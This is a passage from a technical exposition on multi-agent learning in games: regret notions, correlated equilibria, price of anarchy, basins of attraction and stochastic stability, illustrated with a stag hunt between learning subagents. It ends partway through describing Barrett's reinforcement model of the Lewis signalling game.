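If all the subagents have vanishing regret, their joint behaviour approaches a kind of equilibrium, though usually a looser kind than Nash's. In a Nash equilibrium the subagents randomise independently. A correlated equilibrium allows their actions to depend on a common signal. Imagine a mediator who draws a joint action from a known distribution and privately tells each subagent its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no subagent, once it knows its assigned action, expects to gain by playing something else. In symbols, for every subagent i and every substitution rule f,

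E[uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ E[uᵢ(f(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ)],

where E is the average over the mediator's draws.

In the stag hunt, the mediator could toss a coin and assign (A, A) on heads and (B, B) on tails. A subagent told to play A knows its partner will too, so it gets 4 by obeying and 3 by switching. A subagent told to play B gets 2 by obeying and 0 by switching. So both obey, and each earns 3 on average. A mediator who always assigns (B, B) also produces a correlated equilibrium.

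A coarse correlated equilibrium satisfies a weaker condition. Each subagent must decide whether to follow the mediator before it learns its assigned action, and its only alternative is to play one fixed action throughout. The alternating rounds of rock-paper-scissors form a coarse correlated equilibrium because no fixed action does better than following the mediator. They are not a correlated equilibrium, since a player told to play paper would know that the opponent was about to play scissors.

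Hartline, following work by Foster and Vohra (1997) and Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), gives a short proof of the link between learning and coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator picks one of T recorded rounds of play at random and assigns each subagent the action it took in that round. A subagent that obeys gets, on average, what it actually earned per round. One that ignores the mediator and always plays a fixed action a gets what a would have earned per round against the others' recorded moves. The most a subagent can gain by ignoring the mediator is therefore its external regret. If no subagent's external regret exceeds δ, none can gain more than δ, so the record is a coarse correlated equilibrium to within δ. As δ shrinks to zero, the record approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

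The same argument works for swap regret. A subagent that learns its assigned action and applies a substitution rule f gets what f would have earned on the record, so it can gain at most its swap regret. If every subagent's swap regret vanishes, the empirical distribution of play therefore converges to the set of correlated equilibria.

These theorems apply to the whole record of play, and the players' current behaviour may never settle. In the rock-paper-scissors game, two players who take turns playing a best reply cycle repeatedly through the six combinations that are not ties. Over time their record approaches a correlated equilibrium with equal weight on those six combinations, but one of them changes its action after every round.

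Nor do the theorems pick an equilibrium from the set. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, prove that for any correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium of a two-player game, some pair of no-regret algorithms converges to it. Each algorithm follows a prearranged schedule of moves whose record matches the chosen equilibrium. If the other player departs from the schedule too often, the algorithm switches for good to an ordinary no-regret rule, so it keeps its guarantee against every opponent. A designer who knows the game could use this construction to steer two subagents to (A, A). The construction works equally well for (B, B), so the good result would come from the designer's choice of schedule and owe nothing to the regret guarantee. (How much the equilibria in these sets can differ in total payoff is a separate matter.)

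### Letting the others react

Since the trouble comes from holding the others' moves fixed, one option is a definition that lets them respond. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out that ordinary regret is peculiar when opponents react, because it assumes the opponent responds to the learner's original actions while the learner secretly plays different ones. A learner could even keep its regret low by provoking the opponent into making every action equally bad.

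They propose policy regret instead. For a learner choosing among fixed actions, it is

maxₐ (1/T) Σₜ [u(a, bₜᵃ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)],

where bₜᵃ is what the others would have done in round t if the learner had played a from the start.

Consider again the fictitious player who starts with weights of 1 on A and 9 on B. Against a partner that always plays B, it also plays B forever, and the partner earns 2T with zero external regret. Had the partner always played A, it would have earned nothing for 18 rounds and 4 in each round after that. Once T exceeds 36, its total policy regret is

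4(T − 18) − 2T = 2T − 72.

After 1,000 rounds that is 1,928 points, or about 1.93 per round. Policy regret includes the gain that external regret left out, because here the first change leads to the second.

A learner can sometimes keep policy regret low. Arora, Dekel and Tewari have the learner hold each action for a block of rounds and feed only the block's average payoff to an ordinary no-regret algorithm. If the partner copies the learner's previous move and each block lasts ten rounds, a block of A averages at least 3.6, even if the partner still plays B in the first round. A block of B averages at most 2.1, so the algorithm learns to play A. This method makes average policy regret vanish against any opponent that remembers only a fixed number of the learner's recent moves, but it learns more slowly. With k actions, the bound on total policy regret over T rounds grows as T^(2/3), compared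 with T^(1/2) for ordinary regret.

No algorithm can do this against every opponent with unlimited memory. Such an opponent might punish the wrong first action in every later round, and the learner has no way to know beforehand which action is wrong.

Subagents that learn from each other pose a different problem. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) use a version of policy regret that changes only the learner's last m moves before each round. They show that two players using common no-regret algorithms, such as exponential weights, already have vanishing policy regret in this sense. This is because the algorithms are stable, so a few different moves by one player barely affect the other's probabilities. They also show that every coarse correlated equilibrium of a two-player game corresponds to a "policy equilibrium", their name for what players without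 policy regret converge to, so (B, B) is still a possible outcome.

The fictitious player illustrates the effect of the limit m. After 1,000 rounds of B, its weights are 1 and 1,009, and a partner would have to play A for 2,018 rounds to make it switch. A comparison that revises only the last ten moves shows ten rounds at a payoff of 0 and no reward. A comparison that goes back to the first round does register the loss, but by then the chance to make the player switch in fewer rounds has passed.

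*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison from fixed actions to strategies that respond to the history of play. One example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 0.6 for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 1. Two players who begin by cooperating and then copy each other's last move get 0.6 per round. Their external regret is large because defecting against the partner's recorded cooperation would have yielded 1. Their regret vanishes under the new measure because a defection would have ended the partner's cooperation.

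This measure is hard to minimise. Liu and colleagues prove that a learner can guarantee low regret only if the strategies it compares itself with change slowly and both those strategies and the opponents' have imperfect memories. They also tested an easier version, which considers changing behaviour in one round at a time. They used a stag hunt that pays 1 each if both players hunt stag, 0.5 each if both hunt hare, and 0.1 to the stag hunter and 0.8 to the hare hunter if they differ. The game's threshold is 2/3, as in the running example. They ran 10,000 simulations from random starting strategies, with players that remembered one, two or three rounds, and report that minimising this regret can lead players to the better equilibrium.

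That result is encouraging, but it rests on simulations of one game, and Liu and colleagues leave a proof about which equilibrium their learners select to future work. Their definition of policy regret also has a limit that no algorithm can remove, because it can reveal a gain only if the partner would react in a way that delivers it. If both subagents play B whatever has happened before, neither would respond to the other's A, so no alternative strategy could earn either of them more than 2, and neither has any policy regret.

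### Pareto-optimal algorithms and Pareto-optimal outcomes

*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) considers a learner that must commit to an algorithm before it knows its opponent's payoffs. The opponent knows the algorithm and plans its moves for the whole game to maximize its own payoff. One algorithm dominates another if the learner does at least as well with it against every possible opponent and clearly better against some. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm dominates it. This definition compares one learner's payoffs across many opponents, whereas the Pareto-optimality of an outcome concerns all the players' payoffs in one game. Calling an algorithm Pareto-optimal therefore does not mean that it prevents equilibria that are worse for everyone.

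Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that every algorithm with vanishing swap regret is Pareto-optimal in their sense. Exponential weights is not Pareto-optimal in at least some games. It scores each action by its payoffs over the entire past, so an opponent can make an action look good in the first half of the game and exploit the learner when it keeps playing that action in the second. In an example from Hartline, the opponent earns about 1 per round this way, although no fixed strategy, even a random one, would have earned it more than 0 against a learner that always gave the best reply.

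In the stag hunt, an opponent that plans ahead helps the learner by playing A in every round. The learner's totals come to favour A, and both end up with 4. When both subagents are learners, neither plans ahead like this. Two algorithms with vanishing swap regret can play (B, B) forever, so the outcome can be Pareto-dominated even though both algorithms are Pareto-optimal. Two copies of exponential weights that start at 0.7 reach (A, A), even though another algorithm dominates exponential weights in some other games.

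## How good or bad the resulting equilibria can be

A no-regret guarantee determines the payoff a collection of subagents will get only if all the equilibria compatible with the guarantee give about the same payoff. In the stag hunt, however, the best equilibrium gives twice the payoff of the worst.

### From 2 to 4 in the stag hunt

The mediator who chose between (A, A) and (B, B) by tossing a fair coin could use a biased one instead, which gives (A, A) with probability q. Neither subagent's reason to obey depends on q, so every value of q gives a correlated equilibrium. Each subagent's average payoff is

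4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2q,

which takes every value from 2 to 4 as q goes from 0 to 1. Two subagents without regret could be earning any of these amounts.

The subagents can earn at most 4 each, the highest payoff in the table. The minimum of 2 comes from action B, which pays 3 against A and 2 against B. Always playing B therefore earns 2 plus the fraction of rounds in which the partner plays A, and a subagent with no external regret earns at least that much. Its payoff can fall to 2 only if its partner almost never plays A. Having no regret thus protects a subagent from hunting stag alone round after round, but it doesn't rule out (B, B), where each subagent earns exactly the minimum.

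### What a traffic light adds

The low end of this range, (B, B), is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, so it doesn't depend on correlation. In many games, a common signal makes everyone better off.

The insist-or-yield game can be pictured as two drivers who reach a crossing together and can each insist on going first or wait. If they randomise independently, as in the equilibrium described earlier, they make the same choice five times out of nine and get an average payoff of only 2/3 each.

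With a traffic light added, each driver is equally likely to get the green light, and the other gets red. A driver with a green light expects the other to wait, so going gives a payoff of 2 and waiting gives 0. With a red light, waiting gives 1 and going gives 0. Both drivers therefore obey the light, and each averages 1.5. Their total payoff is the same as under a rule that the same driver always goes first, but the light splits it equally on average.

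In some games, players who follow a mediator's signals can get a higher total payoff than in any Nash equilibrium. Suppose two cautious drivers get 6 each, a fast driver who meets a cautious one gets 7 while the cautious one gets 2, and two fast drivers crash and get 0 each. A mediator picks one of the three combinations without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and tells each driver only their own part. A driver told to be cautious expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from speeding, and a driver told to speed gets 7 from obeying and 6 from being cautious. Both therefore obey, and their average payoffs are 5 each, or 10 in total, compared with about 9.3 in the best Nash equilibrium.

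A light could also direct the two hunters to (A, A), but only if each expected the other to obey it.

### The price of anarchy

The usual measure of how bad equilibria can get is the price of anarchy. For games with costs, it is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. For games with payoffs, one common version divides the total payoff at the worst equilibrium by the highest possible total payoff. In the stag hunt, this ratio is 4/8, or one half.

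No single guarantee holds for all stag hunts. If (A, A) gave a payoff of 400 instead of 4, (B, B) would still be an equilibrium, and its share of the best possible payoff would be 1/200.

Some other classes of games do have a guarantee, and many of the proofs use a condition that Tim Roughgarden called smoothness. Let cᵢ be player i's cost and C the total cost. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every two outcomes s and s*,

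Σᵢ cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s).

To calculate the left side, start from s, switch one player at a time to its part in s*, record that player's new cost, and add up these costs. Now let s be a Nash equilibrium and s* the best outcome. No player gains from its switch, so C(s) is no larger than the left side. If μ is below 1, rearranging gives

C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(s*).

This argument compares each player's cost with the cost of switching to one fixed action, which is also how external regret is defined. The bound therefore also holds for coarse correlated equilibria and for the average cost of no-regret learners. If each of n learners has regret of at most δ per round, the bound on average total cost rises by nδ/(1 − μ).

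Smoothness works well when a player who switches alone to its part of the best outcome does reasonably well even if everyone else plays badly. In the stag hunt, a player who does this from (B, B) earns nothing. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) states the version of smoothness for payoffs. It guarantees a share λ/(1 + μ) of the best total if, at every outcome, the payoffs players would get by each switching alone add up to at least λ times the best total minus μ times the current total. At (B, B) this requires 0 ≥ 8λ − 4μ, and at a mismatch it requires 4 ≥ 8λ − 3μ. The best choice is λ = 2 and μ = 4, which guarantees 40 percent of the best total, while the worst equilibrium earns 50 percent.

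The standard positive example is the congestion game, in which players choose resources such as roads and each resource's cost depends on how many players use it. If every cost has the form ax + b, where x is the number of users and a and b are nonnegative, the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth. The total cost at any equilibrium is then at most 5/2 times the optimum.

That bound cannot be lowered, because one known example reaches it exactly. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) work through this example in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*. It has three players and six roads, and the delay on each road equals the number of players using it.

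| | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | u1, v1 | u2, v2, v3 |
| **Player 2** | u2, v2 | u3, v3, v1 |
| **Player 3** | u3, v3 | u1, v1, v2 |

If all three players take the direct route, nobody shares a road and each has a loss of 2. If all three take the detour, each u road has one user and each v road has two, so each player's loss is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. A player who switches back to the direct route alone shares one road with one other player and the other road with both, for a loss of 2 + 3 = 5. Since no player gains by switching alone, all three taking the detour is an equilibrium.

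A factor of 5/2 is also a weak standard. Suppose ten players choose between two machines, and each player's delay equals the number of players on its machine. If all ten choose the same machine, each has a delay of 10, for a total of 100. The lowest possible total is 50, so this outcome is within the bound. But any player could choose a machine by coin toss and have an expected delay of 5.5, whatever the others did. Piliouras and colleagues use this kind of case to argue that outcomes can count as "approximately optimal" while every player does far worse than it could have guaranteed for itself.

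Efficiency guarantees often improve as the number of players grows. Anagnostides and Sandholm explain that equilibria in large games approach full efficiency under natural conditions, roughly because each player's influence becomes negligible. The stag hunt with many hunters does not meet those conditions, because one subagent that abandons A lowers everyone else's payoff from 4 to 0, no matter how many subagents there are.

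### Finding anything better than the worst

Where no good guarantee exists, an algorithm might look for a good equilibrium. If the whole payoff table is available, linear programming finds the best correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the table. But the table grows exponentially with the number of subagents, and thirty subagents with two actions each have more than a billion joint actions. Computer scientists therefore usually describe such games succinctly, for instance by a network and a few cost formulas.

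*Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (Barman and Ligett, 2015) proves that for succinct games it is NP-hard even to decide whether any coarse correlated equilibrium has a higher total payoff than the worst one. Efficient algorithms can find some coarse correlated equilibrium in these games, but unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, none is guaranteed to find one better than the worst whenever a better one exists.

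The proof uses a game much like a stag hunt. Barman and Ligett start from a game with n players in which it is NP-hard to tell whether any joint action reaches a target total V. They change it as follows.

1. If every player uses an original action, they split the original total equally.
2. Every player also gets a safe action. A player who is the only one to use it receives V/n, and the others receive 0.
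3. If several players use it, each of them receives ε/n and the others receive 0. The number ε is below V but at least V/n.

Everyone playing safe is an equilibrium, because a player who is the only one to switch gets 0. The total payoff in this equilibrium is ε. No equilibrium has a lower total, since the safe action guarantees each player at least ε/n.

If some coarse correlated equilibrium has a total payoff above ε, the players must sometimes all use original actions, because any combination with a safe player totals at most ε. When they all do, a player who switched to safety would get V/n, and the rest of the time a player who always played safe would be no worse off. The players would therefore prefer safety unless their total payoff from the original actions averaged at least V, in which case some joint action reaches the target. Conversely, if some joint action reaches the target,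 the best joint action is an equilibrium with a total above ε. Deciding whether a better equilibrium exists therefore answers the original hard question.

The problem remains hard if the aim is to raise the worst-off player's payoff or to find a Pareto-efficient coarse correlated equilibrium. It also remains hard for correlated equilibria and for potential games, where simple learning rules usually behave well. Allowing a little regret doesn't help much. Unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-hard problems efficiently, finding an approximate equilibrium that beats the worst total payoff by a factor of just 1 + 1/n is still intractable in general.

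Aggregative games are one exception, where each player's payoff depends only on its own action and a short summary of everyone's actions, such as the total output of a market. For these games, Barman and Ligett give an efficient algorithm that finds an approximate correlated equilibrium with a nearly optimal total payoff.

### Few rounds of play

With two players, the payoff table is small enough for linear programming. In *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning*, Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm (2024) ask how many rounds two no-regret players, each with n actions, would need to produce a nearly optimal equilibrium.

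They count independent pairs of strategies. In each round the two players randomise separately, so a record of T rounds is a mixture of T such pairs. A single pair that meets the coarse equilibrium condition is a Nash equilibrium, and Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that finding the best one is NP-hard. A mixture of n pairs can represent any joint distribution, including the best coarse equilibrium, which linear programming can find.

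Anagnostides and colleagues show that there is little room between these extremes. If T is at most n^(1−γ), for any fixed γ above zero, it is NP-hard to find a mixture of T pairs that is close both to equilibrium and to the best total for such mixtures, where "close" means within an error that shrinks as a power of 1/n. Players with limited computing power therefore need roughly n rounds in the worst case, even if they know the whole table and can communicate and coordinate fully.

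The result rules out a reliable way to reach good equilibria quickly, but it doesn't show that learners can't reach them by playing longer. That makes it less discouraging, because two learners with a thousand actions each will often play far more than a thousand rounds.

Anarchy bounds and hardness results both concern the worst case, but only the bounds guarantee anything about a particular system. The 5/2 bound covers every congestion game with the right kind of costs, so an engineer can rely on it for any such system. A hardness result only rules out an efficient method that works for every game in a class, and the engineer's own game may be easy. The stag hunt is easy in this sense, because anyone can read (A, A) off the table, but two copies of exponential weights that start at 0.5 still go to (B, B).

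### Worst cases that learners avoid

Piliouras and colleagues challenge judging learners by the equilibria that a regret guarantee allows, partly because coarse correlated equilibria can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions. An action is strictly dominated if some other action is better whatever the other learners do.

In their example, two players each choose one of two machines every round. A machine costs a player 1 to use alone and 2 to share. Each player can also pay a useless fee ε, between 0 and 1/2. Suppose the players start on different machines, swap every round, and always pay the fee. Each then pays 1 + ε per round. A player who had stayed on one machine without paying the fee would have shared it in half the rounds and paid 1.5 on average, which is more than 1 + ε. So neither player has any external regret, even though both waste the fee every round.

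The waste counts as swap regret, since replacing each action with the same machine without the fee would have saved ε per round. Correlated equilibria therefore exclude such behaviour. The learners that produce it are also artificial, since they follow prearranged schedules like those of Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli. The example is a fair criticism of the definition but weak evidence about the algorithms people use. It is irrelevant to the stag hunt, where neither action is dominated.

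Their objection to anarchy bounds matters more here, because it suggests that learners may never reach the worst equilibria. Return to the three players on their detours, and let q₂ and q₃ be the probabilities that players 2 and 3 take their direct routes. Player 1 expects to pay 5 + q₂ on the detour and 5 − q₂ − 2q₃ on the direct route. The direct route is cheaper by

2q₂ + 2q₃,

which is positive unless both of the others are certain to take the detour. Any doubt pushes player 1 towards the direct route, which in turn makes the direct route more attractive to the others. Piliouras and colleagues prove that, under a broad class of gradual learning rules, players who start with some probability on every action never approach the equilibrium that costs them 5 each.

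They argue that the equilibrium is unstable because the example can reach 5/2 exactly only if each player is indifferent between staying and switching. They prove instability for this example and a standard one with four players, and expect it in others built the same way. Small changes to the costs make little difference. Reducing the cost of the detour by 0.04 would make the bad equilibrium strict, but player 1 would prefer the detour only while q₂ + q₃ was below 0.02.

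Equilibrium bounds can also understate how badly learners do. Suppose a large population chooses between two identical roads whose delay grows as the p-th power of the traffic. The only equilibrium is an even split, which is also the best outcome. But if drivers react too strongly to recent delays, they overshoot, and most of them take one road one day and the other the next. As their reactions grow stronger, the average delay approaches 2ᵖ times the optimum, or 16 times for p = 4. A smaller learning rate would prevent this, but drivers would have to match it to the size of the population and the shape of the delay function.

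### Why the stag hunt stays stuck

This instability does not help two subagents escape (B, B), because a subagent that switches on its own loses 2, while a player who leaves the detour on its own loses nothing. A's advantage over B is 3p − 2, where p is the probability that the partner plays A. This is negative when p is below 2/3, so a subagent that slightly doubts its partner will play B still does better by playing B. (B, B) is a strict equilibrium, and Piliouras and colleagues agree that ordinary strict equilibria attract nearby play.

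For the stag hunt, the shared payoff of the earlier game with the same best replies is a potential function, because when one subagent switches alone, it changes by exactly as much as that subagent's own payoff. Gradual learning rules of the kind Piliouras and colleagues study climb this function, and (B, B) is its highest point. On the detours, by contrast, the bad equilibrium has the least favourable potential possible.

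They prove that in potential games, apart from degenerate cases, equilibria in which players randomise independently are unstable. This rules out the stag hunt's third equilibrium, which pays about 2.67, as a stable outcome. Subagents could average other payoffs between 2 and 4 if they kept alternating between (A, A) and (B, B), but subagents that learn gradually have no reason to do so. In practice they usually end up with a payoff close to 2 or close to 4.

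In one of Piliouras and colleagues' examples, two players each lose 1 at the good equilibrium, 2 at the bad one, and 3 if they fail to coordinate. Under replicator dynamics, with every pair of starting probabilities equally likely, they end at the bad equilibrium about 26 percent of the time. If the other player chooses the bad action with probability y, that action's advantage is 3y − 2. In the stag hunt, the same formula gives the good action's advantage when the other player chooses the good action with probability y. The percentages are therefore reversed, and from the same spread of starting points about 26 percent of pairs reach the good equilibrium, (A, A), and about 74 percent reach the bad one, (B, B).

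## Which equilibrium learners reach

The split of about 26 to 74 percent comes from a map of starting points. In the stag hunt, a starting point is a pair of probabilities, p that one subagent plays A and q that the other does, so the possible starting points fill a unit square. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a learning rule leads to it.

### Basins of attraction

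The outcome is clear without calculation when p and q start on the same side of 2/3. If both start below it, as they do in 4/9 of the square, B is the best reply for both subagents, so both probabilities fall and the pair ends at (B, B). If both start above it, as they do in only 1/9 of the square, the pair ends at (A, A). In the remaining 4/9, one probability starts above 2/3 and the other below. The subagent with the higher probability becomes less likely to play A, because its partner plays A too rarely, while the partner becomes more likely to play A. The outcome depends on which probability crosses 2/3 first.

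Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, calculated the dividing line for replicator dynamics. Their stag hunt has slightly different payoffs but the same margin between the actions, 3p − 2, so the result carries over exactly. The two probabilities change at the rates

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(3q − 2) and dq/dt = q(1 − q)(3p − 2).

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that the ratio of p²(1 − p) to q²(1 − q) never changes along a path. At the equilibrium where both subagents randomise, p = q = 2/3 and the ratio is 1. Any path leading there must therefore satisfy p²(1 − p) = q²(1 − q). Apart from the diagonal p = q, the solution is

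q = ½(1 − p + √(1 + 2p − 3p²)).

Pairs above this curve go to (A, A) and pairs below it go to (B, B). If one subagent starts at 0.5, the other has to start above about 0.81 for the pair to reach (A, A). The average of the two starting probabilities doesn't determine which equilibrium the pair reaches. A pair starting at 0.9 and 0.4 reaches (A, A), and a pair starting at 0.8 and 0.5 reaches (B, B), although both average 0.65. The area under the curve, where pairs go to (B, B), is (9 + 2√3π)/27, or about 0.7364, which leaves about 0.2636 for (A, A).

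(B, B) has the larger basin because A is worth playing only when the other subagent plays it with probability above 2/3. If that threshold were 1/2, the two basins would be the same size. With more subagents, the basin of the better equilibrium can become much smaller, as the 95.6 percent threshold in the ten-subagent game suggests.

### Weighting equilibria by their basins

Panageas and Piliouras use basins to replace the worst case with an average. They assume that every starting point is equally likely, weight each equilibrium's total payoff by the size of its basin, and compare the result with the highest possible total. In the stag hunt, each subagent earns

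2 × 0.7364 + 4 × 0.2636 ≈ 2.53

on average, or 63 percent of the best payoff. The worst equilibrium gives 50 percent.

The average looks much better when the subagents share a payoff. Suppose both get 1 at one equilibrium, w at the other, and 0 if they fail to coordinate. The worse equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad relative to the better one, because w can be arbitrarily large. But Panageas and Piliouras prove that the best total is never more than about 1.21 times the average. A higher w widens the gap between the two equilibria, but it also means that fewer starting points lead to the worse one.

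No such compensation happens in a stag hunt. Suppose each subagent received an extra 396 whenever its partner played A. The payoff at (A, A) would rise to 400, but the basins would stay the same because each subagent would receive the bonus whichever action it chose itself. The average payoff would be about 107, or 27 percent of the best payoff.

Some games have bad worst cases but excellent average cases. Suppose n jobs each choose one of n identical machines, and a job's delay is the number of jobs on its machine. In some equilibria, jobs choose at random and some machine gets crowded. Replicator dynamics almost never ends at these equilibria, and its average outcome is optimal when measured by the delay on the busiest machine.

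All these averages assume uniform starting points, which is hard to defend for a particular system. Exponential weights, for instance, normally starts every subagent at 0.5. Panageas and Piliouras allow any distribution of starting points, and a designer who knows how the subagents start should use the actual distribution.

### Rare mistakes

Basins describe learners that never act at random once they settle. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, modelled learners that never stop making mistakes, and H. Peyton Young published a related model the same year. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the share of time a collection spends there does not shrink to zero as mistakes become rarer. Foster and Young defined the idea in 1990, according to *Evolutionary games on graphs*. Stochastic stability can select between strict equilibria,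 which is part of its appeal. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, points out that older methods of discarding implausible equilibria, based on whether threats are credible or what a player's earlier choices reveal, cannot do this.

In a simple version of the model, N subagents all play the stag hunt with one another. In each round, a subagent aims for the best reply to the previous round, which is A if more than 2/3 of the subagents played A and B if fewer did. With a small probability ε, it plays the other action by mistake.

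If everyone is aiming for B, about 2N/3 subagents must make a mistake in the same round to move the group to A, while the reverse move takes only about N/3. The probability of m simultaneous mistakes shrinks roughly like ε to the power m, so as ε falls, leaving all-B becomes far rarer than leaving all-A, and only all-B is stochastically stable.

With ten subagents, the exact numbers are seven mistakes to leave all-B and four to leave all-A, which gives the following averages.

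| Mistake rate | Wait to leave all-A | Wait to leave all-B | Share of rounds aimed at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 970 rounds | 12 million rounds | 0.008 percent |
| 1 percent | 500,000 rounds | 860 billion rounds | 0.00006 percent |

The starting point no longer matters in the long run, but the collection may never run long enough for that to hold. With 100 subagents and a mistake rate of 5 percent, even leaving all-A takes about 8 × 10¹⁸ rounds on average. A collection of that size stays in the equilibrium whose basin it started in, so stochastic stability gives an engineer no useful information about it. As *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) recounts, Ellison pointed out in 1993 that such waits can be "incredibly long". He and others later found that the waits can be shorter if the collection can change in small steps.

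When subagents interact only locally, a few mistakes can move the whole group to a different equilibrium. Suppose 100 subagents form a ring and each responds only to its two neighbours. A subagent then aims for A only if both neighbours played A, because one out of two is less than the 2/3 required. If all of them start at A and two adjacent subagents play B by mistake, each of the two now has a neighbour playing B, so both continue with B, and the subagents on either side join them. The block grows by one at each end every round and fills the ring after 49 rounds. At a mistake rate of 5 percent, two adjacent subagents somewhere in the ring make a mistake together about once every five rounds.

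Local interaction speeds the move from all-A to all-B but not the move back. A block of A-players in an all-B ring shrinks from both ends, so a move to all-A would require nearly every subagent to make a mistake at once. The ring therefore reaches all-B, the worse equilibrium, much sooner than the fully mixed population and leaves it less easily.

### Forgetting and noise

Young's model, adaptive play, also mends the endless squabbles of fictitious play. For two subagents it works as follows.

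1. Each subagent draws k rounds at random from the last m and ignores everything older.
2. It takes the frequencies of the other's actions in this sample as its forecast and aims for the best reply.
3. With a small probability, it plays an action at random instead.

Limited memory alone can leave two subagents miscoordinating forever, but here they draw different samples, which breaks the symmetry between them. Foster and Young report that in any coordination game, even without step 3, the subagents eventually play the same strict equilibrium m times in a row if k is at most half of m. After that, every sample contains only that equilibrium, so they never leave it. Foster and Young conjecture that a rule needs both noise and forgetting to guarantee coordination in every coordination game.

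*Nash equilibrium selection by convention* (Bokrantz, 2010) applies adaptive play to the same stag hunt used here. Without step 3, the subagents can settle on either equilibrium, and playing A more often in early rounds makes (A, A) more likely. The noise in step 3 ends the squabbles, but when mistakes are rare, it also keeps the subagents at (B, B) almost all the time, whatever they did at first. For example, if m is 10 and k is 5, two mistakes by one subagent can dislodge (A, A), because a sample with two Bs is only 60 percent A. Dislodging (B, B) takes at least four mistakes.

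### How far the result depends on the mistakes

*Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that the link between risk dominance and stochastic stability holds under fairly wide assumptions about how subagents revise their actions. The link depends more on assumptions about mistakes. Bokrantz describes a variant by Hurkens in which subagents can draw the same past round more than once. A single mistake can then fill an entire sample and be enough to leave either equilibrium, so both equilibria keep a positive long-run probability as mistakes become rare.

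Bergin and Lipman showed in 1996 that a suitable choice of mistake rates can select any stable state of the process without mistakes, according to the summary in *Coalitional stochastic stability*. Suppose that the ten subagents in the table make mistakes 5 percent of the time at all-B but only 0.25 percent of the time at all-A. Leaving all-A still requires only four mistakes, but it now takes about 123 million rounds on average, compared with 12 million for leaving all-B. The subagents would therefore aim for A in about 91 percent of rounds. A learner might well experiment more when it is earning less, as this example assumes, and some rules designed to select the best equilibrium work this way.

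*Spatial effect on stochastic dynamics of bistable evolutionary games* (2014) compares a well-mixed population with one spread out in space. As both mistake rates go to zero, the risk-dominant equilibrium outlasts the other in both populations. If the rates are positive and unequal, which equilibrium lasts longer may change as the population grows.

Imitation can also reverse the result. In a model by Robson and Vega-Redondo, subagents meet in random pairs, play once, and copy whichever action earned more on average across the population. Suppose all 20 subagents play B, then two switch to A by mistake. If those two happen to meet, they earn 4 each while everyone else earns 2, so everyone copies them. Leaving all-A takes at least five mistakes, because with fewer B-players the pairs of A-players keep A's average up. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* reports that the payoff-dominant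 action is stochastically stable in this model, but adds two qualifications. In small populations, which for these payoffs means fewer than five subagents, B is selected again. If only one subagent can revise its action at a time, then at any fixed mistake rate, however low, a large enough population ends up with few A-players.

Attitudes to risk also affect which equilibrium learners reach. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) compares how hard each equilibrium is to escape for learners whose threshold depends on how they treat risk. For example, suppose a subagent scores an action by the average of e^(βu), where u is the payoff and a positive β makes it favour gambles. In the stag hunt, the threshold for A is close to 2/3 when β is near zero. It falls below 1/2 once β exceeds about 0.28, and rare mistakes then favour (A,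 A).

### When the subagents share a payoff

In a two-player, two-action game with shared payoffs, the two standards do not conflict. Let both subagents receive a at (A, A), d at (B, B), b if only Row plays A, and c if only Column does. Suppose (A, A) and (B, B) are strict equilibria and a > d.

If only one player switches away from (A, A), Row loses a − c or Column loses a − b. If only one switches away from (B, B), Row loses d − b or Column loses d − c.

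All four losses are positive and a > d, so (a − c)(a − b) > (d − b)(d − c), and (A, A) is risk-dominant.

Two such subagents can still get stuck at (B, B), but only because of where they started. In the shared-payoff game with equilibria worth 1 and 2, about 26 percent of starting points lead to the worse one. Rare mistakes of the uniform kind now favour the better equilibrium, because it takes more mistakes to leave it than to leave the worse one.

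The proof does not extend to larger games such as the climbing game, where players who use fictitious play and start from a uniform guess about each other's actions end at the worse equilibrium.

### Signalling games

The signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969 are a particularly clear example of how learners can fail even when they fully share interests. A sender sees which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Each state has one right act, and both players earn 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise. The signals have no meaning at the start, so the players must develop a code by trial and error.

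In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) simulated players that learn by simple reinforcement, choosing each action in proportion to its past rewards. His version uses urns that each start with one ball of every kind.

1. Nature picks a state at random.
2. The sender has one urn per state, filled with balls labelled by signal. It draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal on it.
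3. The receiver has one urn per signal, filled with balls labelled by act. It draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs the act on it.
4. Both return their balls. If the act was right, each also adds another ball of the kind it drew.

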